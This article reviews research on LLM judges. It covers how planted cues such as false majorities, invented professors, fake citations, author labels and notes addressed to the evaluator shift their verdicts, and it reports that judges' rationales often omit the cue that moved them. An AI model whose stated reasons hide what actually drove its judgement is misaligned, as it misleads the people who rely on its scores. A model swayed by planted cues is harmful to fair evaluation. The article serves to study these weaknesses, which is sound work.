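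Some of these changes would have happened without any cue. Both studies sampled at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7, and neither reports how many verdicts change on a plain rerun. Qwen3-4B's results with an irrelevant sentence, about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, give a rough idea of that rate. Without reasoning, 10.8% of verdicts changed with the irrelevant sentence and 13.4% with the made-up majority. With reasoning, the figures were 6.2% and 8.2%. The majority claim added only two or three points in either mode, so most of the apparent protection may come from reasoning making verdicts vary less in general.

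I find the padding result more convincing, because there the direction is known.

 
Padding always favoured the worse answer, and reasoning cut the share of changed verdicts from 26% to 17%.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on the type of item. More than half of Qwen3-4B's gain under the majority cue came from maths and programming, where it kept 95.5% of its verdicts with reasoning and 84.5% without. In ordinary chat, the figures were 93.4% and 92.2%. Model size explains less, since GPT-4o and V3 are both very large, but one lost 7 points under the false-majority cue and the other lost 32.

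### Invented experts and other cues

Wang, Lou and colleagues also gave their judges ten-option exam questions. The false majority had little effect on these, lowering no judge's accuracy by more than about 3 points on average over the four subjects. R1's better results therefore mostly reflect how many questions it answered correctly without the cue. Naming an invented professor who endorsed a wrong option lowered accuracy more. The table gives accuracy before and after the professor was added to the prompt.

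| Subject | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 94 → 91 | 60 → 33 |
| Chemistry | 91 → 78 | 51 → 20 |
| History | 69 → 52 | 67 → 49 |
| Psychology | 82 → 70 | 78 → 66 |

R1 resisted the professor far better than V3 in maths and chemistry, where it could often calculate the answer, but no better in history and psychology. This fits the view that reasoning helps when a judge can work out the verdict itself. Other reasoning models may not resist as well as R1. The distilled Llama model lost 32 points in history and 26 in psychology, compared with 17 and 6 for ordinary Llama.

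Invented authority did little harm on the preference sets, and R1's accuracy on one of them, Emerton, rose from 68% to 81%. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that a citation prompts the judge to check more carefully. But their printed preference example attaches a fake book reference to the wrong answer, while their exam example has a Harvard professor state what the answer is. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that inspect the work of AI agents, found that asserting a verdict moves a judge far more than asking it to check for one. The different cues may therefore partly explain why results differ between the preference and exam data.

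R1 was also less affected than V3 by two other cues. Both models favoured whichever answer came second, but on the preference sets V3's accuracy was on average 34.5 points higher when the right answer came second, while R1's was 11 points higher. On Emerton, adding a remark that the right answer "will go hiking this weekend" lowered V3's accuracy by 30 points and R1's by 12.

### How a trace drifts towards the majority

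One abridged trace shows R1 giving in. Two answers both state that Captain Corelli has a passion for music and romance, and the prompt claims that 90% of people prefer A. R1 begins by noting that the facts are the same and decides to judge on completeness. It then takes the 90% as a sign that it has missed something, rereads A, gives it credit for mentioning the context, and picks it. The reasons at the end sound independent, although R1 went looking for them only after reading about the majority. (Judges' final rationales rarely mention such cues at all, according to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026).)

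This is not obviously bad reasoning. When two answers are nearly equal and the "right" one is whichever people preferred, a report that 90% of people prefer A would be excellent evidence if true, and R1 had no way to discover that it was false. On a maths problem, the judge's own calculation can outweigh the report. That may be why judges are most easily misled on preference data. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) also found preference judgments at least as easy to sway as factual ones.

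Wang, Lou and colleagues tried three remedies on the Truthy set and on chemistry: a warning about the specific biases, a general instruction to check for bias, and five worked examples of resisting a cue. The table shows the five judges' average accuracy under the majority cue.

| | No remedy | Warning | Self-check | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy | 47 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| Chemistry | 50 | 48 | 58 | 54 |

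On Truthy, V3 reached 72% with the warning, while R1 reached 50% without it and 68% with it. A paragraph of warning thus protected V3, a direct judge, better than a long reasoning trace alone protected R1. Under the majority cue in chemistry, the self-check raised V3's accuracy by 13 points and R1's by 11, although Wang, Lou and colleagues consider it especially effective for reasoning models.

The remedies may work partly because judges learn to reject the answer the cue supports. With the worked examples, R1 scored 75% on Truthy despite the cue, compared with 63% with no cue. The cue always backed the wrong answer, and the majority is also wrong in the printed example, so the judges may have picked up this pattern. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar result: Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when an answer contained a planted note to the evaluator, which suggests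 that it treated the note as evidence against the answer. A judge that did this with majority cues would do worse when the majority was right, and a test with truthful cues would reveal the problem.

### Text that only looks like reasoning

Reasoning models are trained on many traces in which "wait" or "let me think" comes shortly before a better answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues suspected that this training leads the models to favour whatever follows such a phrase. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, the DeepSeek models favoured the later answer more strongly. This included V3, perhaps because DeepSeek had trained it on the output of an R1-series model.

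Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, extended the test to 17 models, up to GPT-5. They put short phrases of this kind between the answers, with the wrong answer always second. They conclude that reasoning models are the less robust group, and by the share of changed verdicts they are right: 25% on preference data, compared with 20% for ordinary models. But the reasoning models lost less accuracy. Averaging the results for the three phrases gives a fall of about 5 points for them and 7 for the ordinary models. (The paper's own summary row has larger falls, about 8 and 9, in the same order.)

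The extra changes must have partly cancelled out, as random ones would. For example, on history questions, "let me think" changed 38% of o1-mini's verdicts but lowered its accuracy by 10 points, so 24 of every 100 verdicts went from right to wrong and 14 went from wrong to right.

In a second test, Wang, Tang and colleagues added false support for the wrong answer after the two options. They used three forms: a one-line appeal to experts or common knowledge, a short step-by-step argument, and a passage written to look like reconsideration. The next table pairs three reasoning models with the most closely related non-reasoning models and gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three forms.

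| Reasoning / ordinary model | Truthy | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / V3 | 55 / 51 | 83 / 33 |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 60 / 53 | 32 / 33 |
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 chat | 70 / 60 | 62 / 65 |

The reasoning model did better in all three pairs on Truthy, the preference set, contrary to what the paper's summary suggests. In chemistry, R1 was the only reasoning model that did better than its counterpart. R1 also showed far more chemistry knowledge than V3 in the earlier study, so the gap between them doesn't measure only resistance to misleading cues.

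On Truthy, the one-line appeal ("many experts agree") did more harm than the step-by-step argument, with reasoning models averaging 44% and 60% respectively. A judge can check the steps of an argument but has nothing to check in the bare appeal. In one trace, R1 repeats the line about experts and writes that it will reason for itself, but ends by assuming that the experts must like the answer because it is helpful.

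Wang, Tang and colleagues also warn that asking reasoning models to reflect can lower their accuracy on Truthy by 8 points. That fall comes entirely from o1-mini, whose listed accuracy drops from 99% to 20%. The average accuracy of the other nine did not change.

The genuine reasoning behind an answer can also mislead a judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions and showed judges its answers with and without its reasoning. Qwen3-8B got 23% of the questions right. As a judge, it accepted half of the wrong answers when shown them alone and 86% when also shown the reasoning. With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers (8%, down from 29%) but rejected more right ones (44%, up from 9%). All the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so the study doesn't show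 whether a judge that reasons for itself would be harder to persuade.

### Judges in late 2026

The majority cue no longer seems to sway newer judges much, but appeals to authority still do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts the verdict changes expected by chance, which the 2025 studies did not do. When a made-up majority favored the worse answer, its five LLM judges from 2026 changed 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, and none showed a clear bias by the study's standard. With invented authority, they changed 9 to 32 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, and three of the five showed a clear bias.

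Reasoning doesn't appear to stop judges from being swayed by appeals to authority. *To Jev or Not to Jev* compared judges with reasoning on and off in November 2026, and fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every LLM judge it tested, including Claude Opus with reasoning on. That figure isn't corrected for chance, but it is high for a strong model. A citation is hard to dismiss by reasoning alone because a judge without a search tool can't look it up.

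### A test that would settle the conflict

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to have one hybrid model judge the same pairs of answers with and without reasoning. In each mode, the model would see every pair five times: once with a majority favoring the right answer, once with a majority favoring the wrong answer, once with an irrelevant sentence, and twice with no cue. Half the pairs would have a verdict that the judge could work out, and the other half would depend on preference. Researchers would then report the share of right verdicts that change when the majority favors the wrong answer, minus the share that change when the judge sees the same pair again with no cue.

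If Jayarao and colleagues are right, reasoning should lower that figure on both kinds of pair, but if Wang, Lou and colleagues are right, it should do so only where the judge can work out the answer. The truthful cues would show whether a judge that resists the majority is ignoring it or opposing it. To have an 80% chance of telling a 20% loss from a 25% loss, the test would need roughly 1,100 right verdicts in each mode. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, that means nearly 1,600 pairs of each kind. The sets of 100 used in 2025 were much too small. The test would also have to include models of several sizes, since Qwen3-4B and R1 differ in size, training and nearly everything else.

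## Whether reasoning makes scores better justified

Reasoning before scoring gives people something to read as well as a number. A student can see why an essay got a 4, and a developer can see why a new model lost a comparison. But "this judge justifies its scores" can be any of four claims:

- The judge states a reason.
- The reason is true of the text and supports the score.
- The reason is what moved the score. This is faithfulness.
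- The reason helps a person notice when the score is wrong.

The first claim is true of any model that can write. The others need support, and early research on judges' explanations provided little evidence about their faithfulness. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), those studies either didn't evaluate the explanations or assessed qualities such as coherence and stability, which a wrong explanation can also have.

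### One essay with two labels

Suppose an essay argues that a town should make its buses free. It takes a clear position and answers the main objection, which is cost, but claims without evidence that traffic would fall. A judge scores the essay from 1 to 6, and the form above it includes a line about the author. When the line is "university graduate", the judge gives a 5 and writes that the essay takes a clear position and deals with the main objection. If the line is changed to "left school at 16", the judge gives a 4 and writes that the claim about traffic has no evidence behind it.

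Both rationales are true, and each supports its score. A teacher who checks the second one will see that the evidence is missing and accept the 4. The essay has both merits and faults, so the judge could find true reasons for either score. But the essay was the same both times, so if the scores keep differing over repeated runs, the line about the author caused the difference. Neither rationale mentions that line.

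Reading one rationale more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem. It only appears when someone changes the label and compares the results.

### Swapping an irrelevant label

In the cue-swap test, researchers make this comparison on many items. They take pairs of answers and add a label to each, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. They record which answers the judge picks, swap the labels and run the judge again. Then they measure how much the choices changed and count the rationales that mention the label.

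*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72 times when it was labelled with the newer date and 42 times when it was labelled with the older one. Neither judge mentioned a label in any rationale.

The shift is a net figure, so it is the smallest number of verdicts that can have changed. GPT-4o may have changed 30 verdicts, all in favour of the newer date, or 40 in that direction and 10 in the other. For the same reason, a shift of zero doesn't prove that a label had no effect.

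*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the test in February 2026 to six judges and six kinds of label (the date, the source, and the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity). The judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. For five of the judges, the table shows the shift towards the newer date, in points, and the percentage of rationales that mention the date.

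| Judge | Factual answers, shift | Factual answers, mentions | Stories, shift | Stories, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had by far the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the date.

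The date appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's rationales, and its shift was about the same size as GPT-4o's. This makes Qwen3-235B seem much more open about the date's influence, but the 57% includes rationales for verdicts that didn't change. If every change favoured the newer date, 32 verdicts in 100 changed, so at least 25 of the 57 percentage points come from pairs where the date made no difference to the verdict.

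The ethnicity labels show more clearly that mentioning a label is weak evidence that it affected the verdict. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its rationales and Gemma 3 in 25%, but the shifts were only 3 points and zero, respectively. GPT-4o's result with the date label is easier to interpret, because at least 30 verdicts changed and no rationale gave the date as a reason.

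Averaged over all the labels and judges, shifts were larger on stories than on factual answers (23 points against 18), but judges mentioned the label less often (2% against 10%). With the education label, Qwen3-235B's choices on stories shifted by 74 points towards the educated author, yet it mentioned education in only 13% of its rationales, compared with 76% on factual answers. Perhaps a judge is more likely to mention a label when it sounds like a respectable reason. A recent date or a good education is some reason to trust an explanation of a scientific question, but neither is much of a reason to prefer a story. Part of the shift caused by the date on factual answers may therefore be defensible.

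Neither study tests reasoning before scoring, because the prompt asks for the chosen answer first and a brief explanation second. The six judges in the 2026 study are also instruction-tuned models, not reasoning-trained ones. (Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, but *The Silent Judge* doesn't mention whether it did.) The results show that an explanation added after a score does not reliably show what produced the score. Researchers could reverse the two fields in the prompt as a first test of whether the same is true of reasoning that comes before the score.

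### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, varied how the judge arrives at its verdict. For most of their tests, they had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, so that neither was better and the right verdict was a tie. Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared the paraphrases in three ways:

- Under the direct prompt, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
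- Under structured reasoning, the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decides.
- Under "proof before preference", the judge first writes notes on those four criteria, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries using only the notes, and the totals decide the verdict.

In a note on the ferry summary's accuracy, the judge might quote "in March" beside the article's "until March". That note still counts against the summary even if the judge later learns that an expert wrote the summary.

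Tapwal and colleagues then changed details that shouldn't affect the judgement. They labelled each paraphrase as written by a language model or by an older summarising program, first with the labels reversed and then with the correct ones. They also padded one of the texts or gave it a more confident tone. The table gives the range across the five judges.

| Result | Direct | Structured reasoning | Evidence fixed first |
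|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tie when there were no labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

Structured reasoning helped the judges recognise ties, but it didn't stop the labels from influencing them, and it made them more responsive to padding and tone than the direct prompt did. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns too much credit under criteria such as fluency. Padding may do the same under completeness. A list of criteria can give a judge more opportunities to reward a response for reasons unrelated to those criteria.

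However, the structured prompt may not have produced reasoning before scoring. Tapwal and colleagues describe it as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, but the output format in the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that format, the third method was the only one in which written reasoning certainly came before the verdict, and it was by far the most stable. In that case, the study would support reasoning first, provided that the judge can't rewrite its evidence later.

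The size of the improvement is uncertain. A judge that calls nearly every pair a tie is unlikely to change its verdicts, and these results don't show how often fixed notes would hide a real difference between two summaries. Some verdicts may also have changed because the judges were asked again, whatever the labels were. Under the direct prompt, verdicts moved towards the favoured summary when the labels were correct but hardly at all when they were reversed. This could happen if adding any labels made the judges prefer the first summary. The study has no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

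A judge can also give stable verdicts without giving faithful reasons. It can see the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could influence which passages it quotes. Tapwal and colleagues accept this and treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

### How often reasoning-trained models acknowledge a cue

The best evidence on long reasoning comes from exam questions rather than scoring. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to one option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They kept only the cases where the cue switched the model's answer to that option. Another language model then checked whether the written reasoning indicated that the answer would have been different without the cue. Repeating the professor's opinion didn't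 count.

This measure is stricter than the cue-swap test's mention rate, and it excludes cases where the cue had no effect. All the models reasoned step by step before answering, so the comparison is between models trained to reason at length and models only prompted to do so. The table shows how often the reasoning described the cue's influence.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
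|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| A black square that marks the right option in earlier examples | 25% | 3% |
| An answer planted as the model's own | 6% | 0% |

Responses from DeepSeek-V3, the model most closely related to R1, mentioned the professor's influence 7% of the time. For two other reasoning models, from Google and Alibaba, the rates were 68% and 47%. But when a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model's responses mentioned that this had changed the answer.

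Models switched 1% to 5% of their answers even without a cue, so a few of the changed answers would have changed anyway, but too few to explain the gap between R1 and the other models. R1's reasoning was a much better record of what influenced it, but it still didn't mention the professor in about 40% of cases or the black square in about 75%.

Chua and Evans think the difference may come from how the models learned. Training often rewards ordinary chat models for how their whole response reads, and a response that defers to a professor reads badly. When they used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a reward, it preferred responses that hid the cue's influence. R1's early training rewarded only the answer and the format, so it did less to encourage tidy arguments. The evidence is indirect, because Chua and Evans couldn't test the reward models that companies used.

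*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that training judges with rewards only for the verdict made their reasons match human reasons less well. A model can also state that a cue influenced its score and still give poor reasons for that score.

Users also can't always see a judge's full reasoning. R1's trace is public, but users of Anthropic's models see only a summary, which could omit an acknowledgement that the trace contained. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

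*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classifies judges' written reasoning by whether the judge checks the answer itself. On items they judged correctly, two Qwen3.5 models worked out or evaluated the answer themselves almost every time. gpt-oss did this when the transcript contained no agreement it could rely on. When it could read opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it tended to rely on them, even when its verdict was right. This classification shows whether the written reasoning contains checking, but not whether the checking determined the verdict.

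Researchers can investigate what decided a verdict by intervening inside the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal activations of 41 open-weight judges as they ran. Edits in the middle layers changed the verdict at a stage before it could be read directly. The researchers also located the pathways that carry a preference for longer answers or for a position in the prompt. Biases can therefore be traced inside a judge even if its rationale never mentions them. Like the probes that estimate a judge's uncertainty, this method doesn't work on most commercial models.

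### Checking a rationale against the text

Perhaps it matters less than it seems whether a judge's stated reasons are faithful to how it produced the score. A teacher deciding whether an essay deserves a 4 doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. If the judge writes that the essay's claim about traffic has no evidence, the teacher can check the essay and reject the reason if it is false. A true reason is useful to the student even if it isn't what produced the score.

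This is a good reply, but its value depends on how often the reasons are sound. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists rated judges' criticisms of AI agents doing customer service and data analysis. The judge read each of an agent's steps, reasoned about it, wrote a short critique and then decided whether the step contained an error. The raters marked each critique as correct, as pointing to a real error but explaining it badly, or as flagging something that wasn't an error. On a sample that all three rated, their agreement (alpha) was 0.78.

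| Judge | Critiques | Correct | Real error, poor explanation | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

More reasoning clearly improved gpt-oss-120b's critiques, mostly by reducing false alarms. Among critiques that pointed to a real error, the share with a correct explanation rose more modestly, from 59% to 69%.

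Qwen3-235B, which isn't trained to reason at length, did as well as gpt-oss-120b at high effort by this measure, although its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. But it found fewer errors, with 148 correct critiques against gpt-oss-120b's 250. Pisupati and colleagues had people review only what the judges flagged, so the study can't show how many errors all three judges missed.

Even a reasoning-trained model can pick the right answer for a poor reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares the reasons that judges list with those that human experts gave for the same choice. o3 and o3-mini picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements within a length limit of 100, and both models correctly preferred answer B. o3 checked the length and found that A broke the limit, while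 o3-mini relied on B's heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether it was true.

o3-mini's reason is true of the text. B does have that heading, and a reader who checked would find it. It just doesn't show that B obeyed the limit. Checking a rationale therefore involves asking whether a true reason is a good one, which takes more judgment than finding a quotation.

Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. That figure probably understates how many of the models' reasons were sound, because a judge can have a good reason that the expert didn't write down. A test with planted errors avoids this problem because the errors are known in advance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* to measure how often a judge with the right verdict also gave a supporting reason. On hard items, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 83% of the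 time (95% interval 50% to 100%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash 44% (11% to 78%). The intervals are wide enough that the gap may be due to chance, and Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory.

### Whether rationales help people catch wrong scores

A rationale is most valuable when it helps someone notice a wrong score. It can do this only if rationales for wrong scores look different from those for right ones.

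Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIMEAPE* that reasoning before scoring usually doesn't make scores better justified. Twelve language-model judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared answers in seven languages and wrote a rationale before each verdict. People then read some of the rationales, without seeing the answers, and decided which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they decided that 87% of the rationales supported that wrong verdict and 2% supported the right one. Most of the rest were too vague to tell.

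Part of this result is unavoidable, because a rationale that supports one verdict can't also support another. Still, judges seldom seem to argue for the right answer and then output the wrong one, so reasoning first rarely gives readers a contradiction that would reveal the error. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from one human annotator's choice, and many of those choices were ties, so some of the judges' arguments may have been reasonable.

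Mikhailov and colleagues compared the judges' rationales with human ones. By an automatic measure, rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23% of the human reasoning, while those for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39%. A reader who had already thought about the answers might notice what was missing, but that reader would already have done much of the judge's work.

Writing the rationales also did little to improve agreement with the human choices. When the judges rated all five qualities together, asking for rationales raised their average F1 by 1.4 points, but the gain came from three weak judges that gave more usable verdicts when they had to explain them. The other nine lost about half a point on average. When the judges rated each quality separately, rationales lowered F1 by 1.5 points.

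None of these studies showed people the text, score and rationale and counted how many wrong scores they caught. An experiment could give one group of teachers essays with the judge's scores and another group the same essays with scores and rationales. It would need to count the correct scores that teachers overturned as well as the wrong ones they caught, since a persuasive rationale could lead them to miss more wrong scores and overturn more correct ones. Each group would have to see nearly 400 wrong scores for the experiment to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%.

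Cost is another problem. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that human checking costs about $0.60 per rationale, assuming three people spend a minute each. If the text is short, they could score it themselves in that minute. GPT-6 Astra did the same check for about $0.017, and people agreed that 238 of the 247 rationales it accepted were grounded. It was stricter than they were, rejecting 33 that most of them accepted.

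Automatic checking works much less well when the question is vague. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. One judge did far better on a more specific question, which was whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. It rated a valid explanation above an invalid one about 96% of the time. It helps to ask about a testable consequence of the stated reason.

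The reply about checking is therefore strongest when one true reason nearly determines the score. If a judge marks down the ferry summary for getting the closure date wrong, anyone can confirm the error, which alone justifies a low score for factual consistency. It makes little difference whether the judge noticed the error before or after choosing the score. The same goes for a wrong step in a maths solution.

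Checking the rationale helps least with work like the essay on free buses, where true reasons could support several scores. Checking can confirm that the traffic claim lacks evidence, but not that the flaw deserves a whole point off, or that the judge would take off the same point if a graduate had written the essay. So a school could verify every rationale and still treat one group of students unfairly.

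Unfaithful or mistaken reasons also cause problems when someone acts on them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that uses the judge's reason for rejecting a text as the instruction for rewriting it. If the judge rejects a bad text for the wrong reason, the rewrite addresses a problem the text didn't have. The system therefore uses a second model to compare the judge's reasons with human ones. On 300 texts that both the judge and a person had rejected, the second model's conclusions matched those of trained raters 98.6% of the time. This check can find bad reasons only if people have first written good ones for comparison.
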